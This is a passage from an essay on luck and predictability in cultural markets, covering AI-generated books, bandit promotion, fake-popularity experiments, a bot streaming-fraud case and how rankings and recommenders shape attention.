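With an exponent of 1.1, the catalogue's income in a typical year is about 30% below its long-run average, because rare, huge hits pull the average up. Making the catalogue 100 times larger would reduce the typical percentage swing in income by only about a third, compared with more than 80% when the exponent is 2.

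An exponent of 1.1 is realistic for at least one kind of online sharing. *Can Cascades be Predicted?* (Cheng, Adamic and colleagues, 2014) found a tail exponent of about 1.1 in reshare counts for the most reshared photos on Facebook. Income from songs may follow a different exponent, and the number of listeners in the world limits even the biggest hit.

### The random long tail

Cheap production is worth most when success is hard to predict, as Aguiar and Waldfogel (2018) argue in *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products*. Suppose a record label has nine demos and can afford to release three. If it can judge them perfectly, it releases the best three, and when costs fall, it adds only the six worst. If it has to choose blindly, there is a two-in-three chance that the best song is among the six it rejected, which it can release once costs fall.

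The usual "long tail" argument is that online shops have room for obscure works that few people want. Aguiar and Waldfogel call their version the random long tail, because some of the added works turn out to be popular.

They estimated its value for recorded music, where the number of new products tripled between 2000 and 2008 as costs fell. They modeled demand using sales of digital singles in 17 countries, then asked what American listeners would have lost in 2011 if the least promising two-thirds of that year's new songs, about 90,000, had never come out. They judged a song's promise from information such as the artist's past sales, genre and record label, which explained 32.3% of the variation in success, measured on a roughly logarithmic scale.

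Without those songs, listeners would have lost $10.09 million of *consumer surplus*, the value they get from music beyond what they pay for it. If label executives had perfect foresight, the missing songs would have been the year's worst sellers, and the loss would have been $0.51 million. The long tail was therefore worth almost 20 times as much when executives couldn't perfectly predict sales as it would have been if they could. The model also implies that the cost of releasing a song had to fall from about $1,800 to $19 for the number of new songs to triple.

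The ratio depends heavily on how well labels can forecast success. When Aguiar and Waldfogel raised the forecasts' R² to 0.434, the ratio fell from about 20 to 7.6. An AI system that could predict hits would make mass release less valuable, since its owner could release fewer, better-chosen songs.

Even the larger loss is small compared with the $7 billion that Americans spent on recorded music in 2011. It may also be an overestimate, because Aguiar and Waldfogel infer a song's quality from its sales, so a song that sold well through luck counts as a good one. If that song had never come out, an equally good one might have taken its place, and listeners would have lost little.

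### What happened when books became cheap to write

Language models have since made books much cheaper to produce. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, found that monthly ebook releases on Amazon rose from about 100,000 in 2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025. They ran an AI detector on 1,000-word samples from about 48,000 books and estimated that more than half of the books released in 2025 contained AI text.

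Reimers and Waldfogel found no detectable improvement in the popularity of the top 200 books per category each month, measured by number of customer ratings. If the extra books had been as good as earlier ones, the 200th most popular new book in a category would have become as popular as the 67th had been. Popularity did improve among lower-ranked books with modest readerships. The many-attempts calculation applies only to comparable attempts, and most of the extra books were not comparable with the ones at the top.

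AI books had an average of 5.9 ratings, compared with 81.9 for human-written books, partly because many of the human-written books were older and had had more time to collect ratings. After adjusting for age and comparing books from the same category and month, Reimers and Waldfogel estimated the gap at 61%. When they compared books by the same author, only a little over a third of that gap remained, so much of it reflects who uses AI. The gap also narrowed between 2023 and 2025, and today's models are better than the ones that wrote these books.

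The benefit to readers was much smaller than the growth in releases. Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that AI books raised consumer surplus by about 7% in 2025. In the paper's January version, they had expected an eventual gain of a quarter to a half. The latest version, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, describes the gain only as modest. In an extreme case from the January version, one author's 456 titles had received a total of 37 ratings.

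Some AI books have sold very well. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined the full text of 14,419 novels, nearly all self-published. Novels with more than a quarter AI-generated text made up 20% of the books, 12% of sales and 10% of the top-selling 5%. Their share of sales grew from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026. The most successful author name took in $1.7 million from eight titles, so the biggest earnings did not come from the most attempts.

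Revenue has not kept up with supply. Between the first quarters of 2023 and 2026, the number of titles in the sample that sold any copies grew 19.2-fold, while revenue grew 8.9-fold. Part of that difference arises because the study includes only books released since January 2023, so every book was new at first, but later many were older and probably selling less. A fairer comparison counts only each book's pre-orders and first 90 days of sales. By that measure, revenue per selling book fell in six of eight genres between 2023 and 2025, and in seven of eight among books with no AI text.

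Goldberg and Lam (2025) found something similar in a marketplace for images, where generative AI brought in many new sellers and increased the variety and quality of the images sold, but reduced the production of images made without AI.

None of this research looked at generators trained on attention. It shows what cheap attempts achieve when most of them are ordinary.

### Backing what rises

A producer who releases many works can also watch the first responses and spend the promotion budget on whatever is gaining popularity. The producer then predicts hits from early responses, which is much easier than predicting them before release.

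Cheng and colleagues took about 150,000 Facebook photos that people had reshared at least five times and tried to predict which would reach ten reshares. About half did, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. Their model was right 79.5% of the time using everything known at the fifth reshare, 78% using only timing, such as how quickly the first reshares came, and 55.8% using only features of the photo and its caption, although image analysis was crude in 2014.

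They also followed separate postings of the same photo, a naturally occurring version of Music Lab's parallel worlds. The postings got very different numbers of reshares, but the model could use the early reshares to predict fairly well which postings would spread furthest.

A photo that doubles from five reshares to ten is still far from a hit, however. Cheng and colleagues found that about half of the photos that reached any given size went on to double again. At that rate, about one in 1,000 photos with five reshares would double ten times, to 5,120. An early forecast helps a producer bet on the next doubling, but the producer then has to reassess. Among photos that became very popular, the first few reshares were a poorer guide to which would become the largest.

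Copying can make an early leader easier to spot. In *Predictability in an 'Unpredictable' Artificial Cultural Market*, Ormerod and Glass (2009) looked for a rule that would identify the winning song in each Music Lab world early. Their rule is to pick the leading song once the average number of downloads per song is more than 10% above the median, a sign that a few songs are pulling ahead.

In four of the eight worlds with a ranked list, the song leading at that point went on to win. That point came after only 4% to 5% of all downloads, when the leader had between 7 and 13. A random pick from the 48 songs would be right about 2% of the time. In the eight worlds with the unranked grid, where people copied each other less, the rule never singled out the winner, though the winner was sometimes among several songs tied for the lead. Ormerod and Glass developed the rule on these same worlds, so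 the two worlds with the older audience are a better test. The rule picked the winner in one and the runner-up in the other.

Colbaugh and colleagues used the same data to forecast which songs would win and their final market shares. *Predictive Analysis for Social Processes II* (2009) explains that a producer in such a market should not rely on appeal alone, because appeal is a useful guide when neither of two competing items is likely to dominate, but not when either could. *Early Warning Analysis for Social Diffusion Events* (2012) suggests also measuring how fast an item's market share grows at the start.

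### How a bandit algorithm shifts exposure

A *bandit algorithm* automates the process of watching and promoting. The name comes from a gambler facing several slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", who has to find the best one while losing as little as possible on the others. One simple version works like this:

1. Show every song to a small group of listeners.
2. Calculate the share of listeners who save each song.
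3. Give most of the next showings to the song with the highest share, and divide the rest equally among all the songs.
4. Add the new results to the old ones and go back to step 2.

Suppose a producer has three songs, A, B and C, which 6%, 5% and 4% of listeners would save in the long run. The producer doesn't know these rates and plays each song to 100 people. By luck, A gets 5 saves, B gets 8 and C gets 3. B leads, so in the next round the algorithm plays B to 1,000 people and the other two to 100 each.

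If listeners now respond at the long-run rates, B gets 50 more saves and A gets 6. B's overall rate falls to 58 out of 1,100, or 5.3%, and A's rises to 11 out of 200, or 5.5%. A now leads, so it gets 1,000 showings in the third round. After that round, A's rate is 5.9% and B's is 5.3%.

A recovered because of the equal showings in step 3. An algorithm that always backed the leader would have kept showing B for much longer. A also benefited because the algorithm used here compares save rates rather than totals. After the second round, B had 58 saves and A had 11, so a chart of total saves would have kept B on top.

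Backing the songs that take off works best if listeners cannot see how many others have saved each one. If they can, showing the leading song more often raises its save count, the higher count may attract more saves, and the algorithm can count the effect of its own promotion as evidence of the song's appeal.

### Lucky leaders and scarce listeners

With thousands of songs, some will do well in a small test purely by luck. Suppose all 90,000 songs have the same long-run save rate of 5%, and the company shows each to 100 people. About 12 will get 15 saves or more, at least three times the expected 5. Testing those 12 again on 100 new listeners each would take only 1,200 more showings and would reveal most of the flukes.

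In a public market, a lucky song's lead may keep growing. Duncan Watts wrote in The New York Times that in the Music Lab experiment, a song among the five most appealing had only a 50% chance of finishing in the top five. On average, about half of the top five in each of the experiment's separate groups of listeners were songs that had outdone more appealing ones.

A promoter who only wants a hit may not care whether a song took the lead through luck or quality, since its popularity can attract more listeners either way. But a developer who uses the winners to train the next generator should care, for the same reason that total views make a poor reward.

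The harder limit is the supply of listeners. Testing 90,000 songs on 100 people each takes 9 million plays, and 100 plays per song is too few to give reliable results. A producer needs about 8,000 plays of each song to have an 80% chance of telling a 6% save rate from a 5% one at the usual level of statistical significance. Doing that for the whole catalogue would take more than 700 million plays. A bandit algorithm needs far fewer because it quickly starts playing weak songs less often, but it still has to try every song on somebody.

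AI makes songs and books cheaper to produce, but it doesn't give people more time for them. If readers sample new books 10 million times a month, 100,000 releases get 100 trials each on average, while 300,000 get about 33. Producers then have less evidence about each release when choosing which to promote.

The odds in the original calculation will also fall if every producer follows the same strategy. Suppose 3 million songs come out in a year and audiences have enough attention for 300 hits, which gives each song a 1 in 10,000 chance. If the number of songs triples and the audience stays the same size, there may still be only 300 hits. Each song's chance then falls to 1 in 30,000, and a catalogue of 90,000 songs yields three hits instead of nine. The company could get back to roughly nine by releasing 270,000 songs, but its hits would fall again if its rivals also released more.

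## Whether popularity can be seeded or faked

If listeners follow whatever is already popular, a producer could create a song's early popularity. The practice is older than the internet. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* (2025) mentions claques, groups paid to applaud or heckle at the theatre. A modern producer can ask friends to download a song on its first day, or buy fake plays. Real listeners then either follow the apparent popularity and make the song a real success, or judge the song for themselves and let it fail.

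### An upside-down chart

*Leading the Herd Astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008) tested the effect of false download counts in a later Music Lab experiment with 12,207 participants. Visitors at first saw the true counts. Then, in two worlds, the researchers reversed the ranking of all 48 songs. The most downloaded song moved to the bottom of the list with the lowest count, and the least downloaded song moved to the top with the highest. The second song swapped with the 47th, and so on.

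For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the very best songs eventually recovered, so the inverted chart as a whole did not last. Popularity also followed appeal less closely than before. The false counts reduced total downloads, probably because they led visitors to songs they liked less.

The sociologist Arnout van de Rijt reanalyzed the data in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019) and found more recovery than that summary suggests. The swap had put the less appealing song ahead in 20 of the 24 pairs, and in all 20 that song's share of the pair's downloads then shrank. Visitors had to scroll to the bottom to find the original number one, but among the second half of visitors after the swap, it again got more downloads than the song that had replaced it, by 99 to 58 in one world and 75 to 74 in the other.

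Both findings can be right, because a displayed count includes the false downloads. Suppose a weak song starts with 120 false downloads and a good one with 10, and of the next 150 downloads, 90 go to the good song and 60 to the weak one. The weak song still leads by 180 to 100, but its share has fallen from 92% to 64%. The experiment ended too early to show how many false leaders would eventually have lost their place.

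### Small boosts on real websites

Only a platform's owner could invert a whole chart, so a producer is more likely to give one work a small push. In 2014, van de Rijt, Soong Moon Kang and two colleagues tried this on four real websites. *Success breeds success up to a point* (Healy, 2014) describes their study in detail.

On Kickstarter, where people raise money for projects, the researchers found 200 new projects with no donors and gave money to 100 of them at random. Of the projects they funded, 70% then attracted at least one other donor, compared with 39% of the rest. The funded projects received an average of 2.49 later donations, compared with 1.11 for the others. On the review site Epinions, the researchers picked 305 unrated reviews that they considered very helpful and gave that rating to a random subset. Two weeks later, the reviews they had rated had received an average of 14.9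 positive ratings from other users, compared with 11.4 for the others.

The researchers also gave awards to randomly chosen editors from a group of 521 highly productive Wikipedia editors, and those chosen later received more awards from other people. On Change.org, they added a dozen signatures to each of 100 petitions out of 200 new ones, but the effect was weaker.

Larger boosts added little. In another Kickstarter test, some projects received nothing, some received 1% of their funding goal from one donor, and others received 4% from four donors. Further donors gave to 32% of the projects that received nothing, 74% of those with one early donor, and 87% of those with four. According to van de Rijt, projects with four early donors received 8.2 times as many later donations as those with none, but only 1.9 times as many as those with one, and the difference between one and four could be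 due to chance. Reviews that started with four positive ratings did no better than those that started with one.

Kang concluded in *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014) that "it's the initial boost that matters". A first donation may help mainly because a project with no donors looks unlikely to succeed. Any rival can find a first donor too, and if every project has one, none gains an advantage. The early donations also had no detectable effect on how many projects reached their funding goal, the closest thing to a hit in these experiments.

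Petitions seem especially hard to boost artificially. Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016) repeated the Change.org test on a larger scale and found that added signatures attracted only a few more. In an experiment by Helen Margetts and colleagues, people were only slightly more willing to sign a petition with over a million signatures (67%) than one with fewer than 100 (62%).

In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested the smallest possible boost, a single vote, on a news site similar to Reddit, where users vote comments up or down. They randomly gave some new comments an up-vote, gave others a down-vote and left the rest alone. The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News.

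On this site, a false early up-vote made the first reader 32% more likely to add another, and it raised comments' final scores by 25% on average. According to *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*, false down-votes attracted more down-votes but even more up-votes, so those comments ended with about the same scores as comments the researchers had left alone.

In *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, Taylor (2013) reports that part of the effect of social influence came from people changing their opinions. This complicates Krumme and colleagues' account of Music Lab, in which other people's choices affect which songs visitors play but not whether they download them afterwards. Seeing that others approve may sometimes change how people judge a work they have already tried.

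### When a false lead corrects itself

Van de Rijt gives a simple condition for a false lead to last. If A is the less appealing of two options, its lead can persist only if

P(next person chooses A) ≥ A's share of past choices

Suppose 15% of people would choose A without knowing what others chose, but by chance 95% of the first group chose it. If people go halfway between their own taste and the crowd's, 55% of the second group will choose A. If the second group is as large as the first, A's overall share drops to 75%. Then 45% of the third group will choose A, and its overall share will keep falling.

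Going halfway corresponds to β = 0.5 in the formula by Colbaugh and colleagues, where β is the weight people give to their own taste. A false lead shrinks faster when people rely more on their own taste or when the false signal is further from the truth. If 50% of people would have chosen A on their own, the same 95% lead would draw 72.5% of the next group instead of 55%. A producer can therefore sustain a false lead longer for a song about as good as its rivals than for a bad one.

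A wine tasting by Robb Willer and colleagues shows that false ratings are less persuasive when people can taste that they are wrong. Participants tasted three wines after seeing false ratings attributed to four earlier tasters, which ranked wine 1 first, wine 3 second and wine 2 last. All three were the same wine, but wine 3 had vinegar added. Counting ties as half, 66% of participants rated wine 1 above the identical wine 2. Only 17% rated the wine with vinegar above wine 2, although the false ratings favoured it.

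To test whether correction is complete, van de Rijt asked 5,068 people online to choose between two options in each of seven pairs, which included works of art, wallpapers and song clips. Those who saw no counts of earlier choices chose the less popular option in each pair 31% to 41% of the time. Most of the others saw false starting counts that gave this option about 93% of past choices, for example 120 to 8.

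The first 100 people who saw the false counts chose the weaker option about half the time, which corresponds to a β of roughly 0.7. Later participants saw a smaller lead and followed it less. In all seven pairs, the weaker option eventually lost its lead. Over the whole run, 40.3% of people who saw the false counts chose the weaker song clip, almost the same as the 40.7% who chose it without seeing any counts.

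The effects of early chance were also slowly fading in the original Music Lab worlds, and in experiment 1 they had nearly disappeared. The songs' ranking in the second half of those worlds' downloads matched the independent group's ranking about as well as a sample of that group's own downloads did. In experiment 2, which showed songs in a ranked list, the match was still weaker than it would have been without copying.

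These experiments made it easy for people to check a false signal of popularity. Van de Rijt's participants saw both options side by side and could compare them in seconds. In another version, he showed each participant only the options that two earlier participants had chosen. If both had chosen the same option, the computer recorded another choice for it without asking the participant. Participants in that version sometimes failed to correct the weaker option's false popularity.

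With A's share at 93%, about 86% of participants would encounter only A, 13% would see both options, and fewer than 1% would see only B. If f is A's share and p is the chance that someone who sees both picks A, the next choice goes to A with this probability:

P(A) = f² + 2f(1 − f)p

Let p be the chance that someone who hears both options picks A. The next choice is more likely to go to A than its current share, f, would suggest only if p is above one half. In two of the seven pairs, people chose the weaker option more than half the time, and it locked in. Even when p is below one half, a false lead fades slowly, because listeners can correct it only if they hear the alternative, and few do. If p is 40% and A has a 93% share, the next choice still goes to A 91.7% of the time.

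### What a fading lead is worth

A false lead can bring in real listeners before it fades. Suppose song A starts with 100 fake downloads and song B with none, and 9,900 real downloads follow. The formula by Colbaugh and colleagues gives these averages for A's share of the real downloads:

| Weight on own taste (β) | A's real downloads if the songs are equally appealing | A's real downloads if 40% of people prefer A |
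|---|---|---|
| 1 (no copying) | 4,950 | 3,960 |
| 0.7 | 5,100 | 4,140 |
| 0.5 | 5,400 | 4,500 |
| 0.1 | 8,060 | 7,690 |

With a weight of 0.7, as in van de Rijt's experiment, the fake downloads bring only about 150 extra real ones when the songs are equally appealing, a gain of 3%. With a weight of 0.1, they bring about 3,100, and even the less appealing song wins easily. A service with millions of songs, where each person tries only a few, may be closer to the bottom of the table than an experiment with two options is.

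Van de Rijt accepts that people who can manipulate popularity signals might profit from a temporary disturbance in popularity. That might be enough for a song that stays on the charts for a few weeks.

The field experiments are too short to show whether small boosts last or slowly fade. The Epinions results cover two weeks and the Wikipedia results a month. *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity* (2025) interprets the four tests from 2014 as showing that random early success multiplies later success by a mostly stable factor. The Pólya urn, a model in which people follow only popularity, produces the same pattern on average. But the model also predicts that four early donations should help far more than one, and the evidence for that is weak.

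Promoting a work to real people is different from faking its popularity. *Social media promotion improves job market outcomes* (2026) describes an experiment with economists seeking academic jobs in the 2022–2023 season. The researchers set up a Twitter account to publicise the candidates' papers, gained more than 2,000 followers and asked established economists to take part. The promotion improved candidates' results on the job market. Employers could still read the papers and judge for themselves, so the experiment is better evidence about advertising a song than about inflating its play count.

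### Fake plays without listeners

Fake plays can make money even if they don't persuade anyone to listen. Streaming services commonly divide a pool of royalties in proportion to plays, so undetected plays by bots (programs that imitate users) can take money from other musicians.

Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, used AI to generate hundreds of thousands of songs and bots to play them billions of times. He collected more than $8 million, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m*. Compton (2026), in *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M*, reports that Smith ran up to 10,000 bot accounts at a time. In one month of 2023, the bots generated 80.9 million plays, according to WSOC-TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026). Smith once estimated that 661,440 plays a day would bring in over $1.2 million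 a year, or about half a cent per play.

Prosecutors charged Smith in September 2024 and said the fraud had begun in 2017 (Fortune, 2024). He pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud in March 2026, and a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison on October 6 (US Department of Justice, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*, 2026). Prosecutors had wanted a sentence closer to four years (Cooke, *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*, 2026).

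Earning eight million dollars from music usually requires a large audience, but the published accounts of the case do not describe one. Smith needed AI to produce enough songs, and their appeal hardly mattered because the bots would play anything. Bots don't recommend songs to friends, so their plays can start a real trend only if people notice the inflated counts or a ranking algorithm responds to them.

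Fake plays can also mislead a developer who trains a generator on play counts. Unless the developer removes the fake plays, the generator will learn to make whatever the bots played, even if no person liked it.

The Mechanical Licensing Collective, which distributes certain streaming royalties to American songwriters and publishers, questioned early on how Smith could produce so much music so quickly. It withheld royalties, although Smith and his representatives denied that AI had made the songs. The collective says it is investing further in software that looks for anomalies in the data. The streaming service Deezer judges most plays of fully AI-made songs on its platform to be fraudulent, and it pays no royalties on fraudulent plays.

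A Danish court also punished this kind of fraud in 2024, sentencing a man to 18 months in prison for using bots to inflate the plays of 689 tracks. A higher court raised the sentence to 24 months the next year.

Streaming services have a reason to remove fake plays even when no royalties are at stake. Visitors to Music Lab downloaded less music when the chart was false, and a service may lose listeners if they keep finding songs they don't like on its charts.

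## What ranking and personalized feeds do to chance

A streaming service that removes fake plays still has to decide which songs go at the top of the page. Music Lab's ranked list put the most downloaded songs first. Sorting the same songs differently, or showing each listener a different selection, changes how much early luck matters.

### Sorting by downloads or by appeal

Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Optimizing Cultural Markets*, used Krumme and colleagues' model of Music Lab to compare ways of sorting songs. The model describes a *trial-offer market*, in which people try a product before deciding whether to take it. The next visitor plays song i with this probability:

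P(play i) = vᵢ(Aᵢ + Dᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ vⱼ(Aⱼ + Dⱼ)

Here v is the visibility of the song's place in the list, A is the pull of its title and band name, and D is its number of downloads so far. A is scaled so that it can be added to D. Anyone who plays the song then downloads it with a fixed probability q, its keep rate. The keep rate measures how much a song appeals to people once they hear it, and "sorting by appeal" here means sorting by keep rate.

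Suppose songs A, B and C have equally inviting titles, each counting as 10 downloads. Listeners keep A 50% of the time, B 40% and C 30%. By luck, C already has 20 downloads, B has 10 and A has 5. The top place on the site is three times as visible as the bottom one, and the middle place is twice as visible. If the site sorts by downloads, C's weight is 3 × (10 + 20) = 90, B's is 2 × (10 + 10) = 40 and A's is 10 + 5 = 15. The next visitor therefore plays C with probability 90 ÷ 145, or 62%.

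| | Song A (keep rate 50%) | Song B (40%) | Song C (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads so far | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Sorted by downloads: chance of the next play | 10% | 28% | 62% |
| Sorted by downloads: chance of the next download | 15% | 32% | 53% |
| Sorted by appeal: chance of the next play | 39% | 35% | 26% |
| Sorted by appeal: chance of the next download | 47% | 34% | 19% |

Sorting by appeal also gives people more of what they like, since 41% of plays lead to a download instead of 35%.

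The gap between the two methods widens over time. The sum of a song's pull and its downloads grows at a percentage rate proportional to its visibility times its keep rate. When the site sorts by downloads, that product is 90 for C, 80 for B and 50 for A, so C, the worst song, grows fastest and stays on top unless chance changes the order again. When the site sorts by appeal, the products are 150 for A, 80 for B and 30 for C, and A takes the lead after about 40 more downloads on average.

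*On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* proves that if the site always sorts songs by appeal and their keep rates differ, the best song's share of downloads approaches 100%. This holds for any number of songs, no matter how badly the best one started or how dull its title is.

The market is a version of the urn in which appeal multiplies popularity, with a song's place in the list as a further multiplier. If the better song's place is 1.5 times as visible as its rival's, a 10% advantage becomes 65%. If the better song trails two to one, it then has to grow only about sixfold to catch up, instead of 2,048-fold. But if the rival has the better place because it has more downloads, the better song cannot catch up without luck.

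This market would be ideal for a producer whose generator makes slightly better songs than anyone else's. An advantage the size of AdLlama's 6.7% would eventually be enough to win everything, much as in Rosen's theory. But when appeal determines success this predictably, all the attention goes to one work. The 2022 paper *Reconciling the Quality vs Popularity Dichotomy in Online Cultural Markets* reports a similar conflict in an earlier model, in which markets were less diverse when popularity followed quality more closely.

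### What the platform has to know

The proof assumes that the platform knows every song's keep rate. Abeliuk and colleagues had the platform estimate the rates, starting with ten test listeners per song and adding the result of every later play. If 4 of the 10 testers keep a song and 41 of the next 90 listeners do, the estimate rises from 40% to 45%.

In 400 simulations, each with 50 songs and 20,000 plays, the estimates soon became accurate. When a song's title was unrelated to its keep rate, the best song ended with about ten times as many downloads as the others. In some runs, sorting by downloads left the best song with very few downloads.

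Their platform, however, chose whichever order would produce the most downloads from the next visitor, so the order depended on titles and download counts as well as appeal. This method often failed to find the best song when good songs had dull titles, because a prominent place does little at first for a song that few people want to click.

The ranking that gets the most downloads from the next visitor can get fewer than another ranking over two visitors. In a three-song example from *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, the best ranking for the next visitor averages 0.463 downloads from that visitor, compared with 0.458 for sorting by appeal. Over two visitors, sorting by appeal averages more downloads, 0.975 to 0.946, because an early download makes the best song more likely to be played again. A platform that maximizes engagement minute by minute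 may therefore overlook works that would have brought it more engagement later.

Sorting by appeal may also fail if people copy too strongly. The same paper discusses a rival model in which a product's chance of being chosen is proportional to e^(J × market share + quality), where J is the strength of copying. If J is 4 and two songs are equally good, the one with 90% of the market gets 96% of the next choices, so its lead keeps growing, and any song can end up on top in such a market.

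A platform can weaken copying by hiding popularity counts, but that isn't enough if it still ranks items by them. *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality* (2017) points out that early fluctuations in popularity can produce a lasting ranking even when users aren't shown what others chose.

### Why the platform has more control than the producer

Platforms reportedly show a new post to a small group of users and treat their engagement as a sign of its quality (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2025, *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*). The size of that group determines how much luck is involved.

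Suppose 12% of viewers would like one clip and 10% would like another. The platform shows each to 100 people and promotes any clip that gets at least 15 likes. The better clip passes about 22% of the time and the other about 7%, so the better clip is about three times as likely to pass but still usually fails. If the platform instead shows each clip to 1,000 people and requires at least 110 likes, the better one passes about 85% of the time and the other about 16%.

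An outside producer can make a better clip but can't enlarge the test audience or change the score a clip needs to be shown more widely. The producer also sees only its own clips' results, while the platform sees everyone's. The unpredictability measured in the Music Lab experiment therefore limits a record label or an AI studio more than it limits the company that runs the chart.

Even the platform has to show a clip to people before it can tell how good the clip is, and every test takes up users' time. But this testing can make success follow appeal much more closely than in Music Lab, and a producer that knew the platform did it would have more reason to train its generator on response per viewer.

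### Variety for one person and variety for everyone

Many people no longer see the same list as everyone else. One of China's largest short-video platforms, with more than 400 million daily users, scores each video separately for each viewer. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) explains that the score combines predictions of how long the person will watch and whether they will like or share the video. This is close to ranking videos by their appeal to each viewer.

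Personalized feeds could spread attention by matching people to unusual works. They could also concentrate it on works that are already popular, because their predictions come from what people watched before, and a popular video has far more of that data than an obscure one.

Whether a recommender increases variety depends on whether one measures it for each person or across the audience. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with four users who each consume a different work, A, B, C or D. A recommender then leads all four to consume A and B. Each person goes from one work to two, but the audience goes from four works to two, and the Gini coefficient for the four works rises from 0 to 0.5. The reverse can also happen if people who all used to watch the same mixture each settle into a different niche.

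Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, simulated *collaborative filtering*, the method behind "people who bought this also bought". Such a system recommends what similar customers chose, so it can't recommend something that hardly anyone has bought. In the simulations, individuals could discover more products while overall sales became more concentrated.

*How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017) reports an experiment on the Canadian website of a large North American retailer. For two weeks in August 2013, the site randomly assigned its 1,138,238 visitors to see recommendations based on what other people had bought, recommendations based on what others had viewed, or none. The recommendations raised purchases per visitor by about 5%.

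Recommendations also made total sales more concentrated, and those based on purchases had a larger effect than those based on views. Individual shoppers did not buy a narrower range of goods. They explored new kinds of product, but similar shoppers explored the same ones.

Sales of obscure products rose, but their market share fell because sales of popular products grew faster. For example, if sales of popular items rise from 900 to 1,000 and sales of obscure ones from 100 to 105, the obscure items' share falls from 10% to 9.5%. Lee and Hosanagar conclude that makers of niche products can't simply wait for a recommender to find their customers.

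The retailer sold mostly non-cultural goods. Films, music and books made up one of its 16 categories, which also included groceries and car parts. A shopper who buys a recommended toaster is also unlikely to want another next week, whereas a listener can play new songs all day.

### The Spotify experiment

Holtz and colleagues found the opposite pattern on Spotify. In spring 2019, they studied 852,937 paying subscribers who had never played a podcast there. Everyone saw a shelf of ten podcasts to try. For one group, a neural network picked the podcasts based on each person's music history. The other group saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of the same sex, age group and country.

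Personalized recommendations raised podcast plays per user by 28.9%, mainly because more people tried a podcast. Among those who did, the variety of subjects they listened to fell by 11.5% for individuals but rose by 6.0% across the whole group.

To measure one person's variety, Holtz and colleagues used *Shannon entropy*:

H = −Σ s ln(s)

Here s is the share of a person's plays in each of Spotify's 13 subject categories. Someone who plays only comedy scores 0, and someone who splits their plays equally between comedy and true crime scores 0.69. The fall in individual variety may partly reflect a change in who was counted, because the comparison includes only people who played something, and personalization changed who those people were.

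The contrast with Lee and Hosanagar comes partly from the control groups. The retailer's saw no recommendations, and Spotify's saw a popularity chart. A recommender can concentrate attention more than a shop without recommendations does and less than a chart does. The two studies also measured different things. Attention can be spread evenly across subjects even if each subject has one enormous hit, so the Spotify result doesn't show that the biggest podcasts lost listeners.

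### What better recommenders did at Netflix

Newer work at Netflix does measure attention to individual titles. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical model of how two million American subscribers chose among about 7,000 titles to estimate what would happen if Netflix replaced its recommender.

| Replacement for the current recommender | Estimated change in engagement |
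|---|---|
| Matrix factorization, the method Netflix used about ten years earlier | −4% |
| The same popular titles for everyone | −12% |
| Random titles | −16% |

Matrix factorization predicts a person's tastes from patterns shared with other viewers. This method and the popularity list would both make viewing much less varied. Random picks would lose the most engagement and add hardly any variety.

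Recommending a title to an average user roughly triples the chance that the user watches it, which suggests that placement strongly influences what people try. The people who actually receive a recommendation are much more likely to watch than average users who don't. Zielnicki and colleagues attribute 51% of that difference to the recipients' existing tastes, 42% to the added effect of recommending a title to people it suits, and only 7% to exposure itself. A producer who bought a title prominent placement for everyone would therefore miss much of the benefit of recommending it to the right people.

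These figures come from a model, although its predictions of how viewers switch between titles matched a randomized experiment fairly well (R² = 0.73). *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports a direct test on 8.6 million subscribers. For 60 days in early 2025, Netflix kept one group on an unchanged recommender and gave the other every improvement its engineers released.

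The improvements moved plays from "superstars", the most-played 5% of titles, to titles ranked between the top 5% and the bottom half. Plays of the bottom half hardly changed. Viewing time rose by 0.37%, and the number of different titles each person watched rose by 1.2%.

Aridor and colleagues measured concentration with the *Herfindahl–Hirschman index*, the sum of the squared market shares. Four songs with shares of 5%, 10%, 15% and 70% have an index of 0.525, while four songs with equal shares have an index of 0.25. The index fell by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for plays. In the four-song market, a 1.2% fall would reduce the leader's share from 70% to about 69.5%. The effect is tiny, but it came from only two months of routine changes, none of which Netflix designed to spread attention.

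Aridor and colleagues argue that a recommender suggests a superstar when it can't predict what someone wants. As it learns more from the same data, it can identify people who would prefer something less famous. Superstars had little to gain because the system already matched them well. The least popular titles had too little data and too few people who would have liked them best.

This is discouraging for anyone who plans to upload thousands of unknown clips and let the algorithm find their audiences. A recommender that examines the content of videos needs less viewing data, so it might help such clips more. *NEXT* (2026) describes one that uses a model of images and language to work out which video would sensibly follow what someone has watched. In tests on a short-video platform with about 100 million users, adding it raised viewing time by 0.53% and the number of different videos shown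 by 0.51%. The published averages don't show how much of either increase went to unknown creators.

All four experiments compared groups of users in a single version of the market. None reran the market as Music Lab did, so none shows whether personalized feeds make it easier to predict which works win. Even if a feed spreads attention over more works, which of several equally good ones it promotes could still depend on chance.

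### How a platform divides attention among creators

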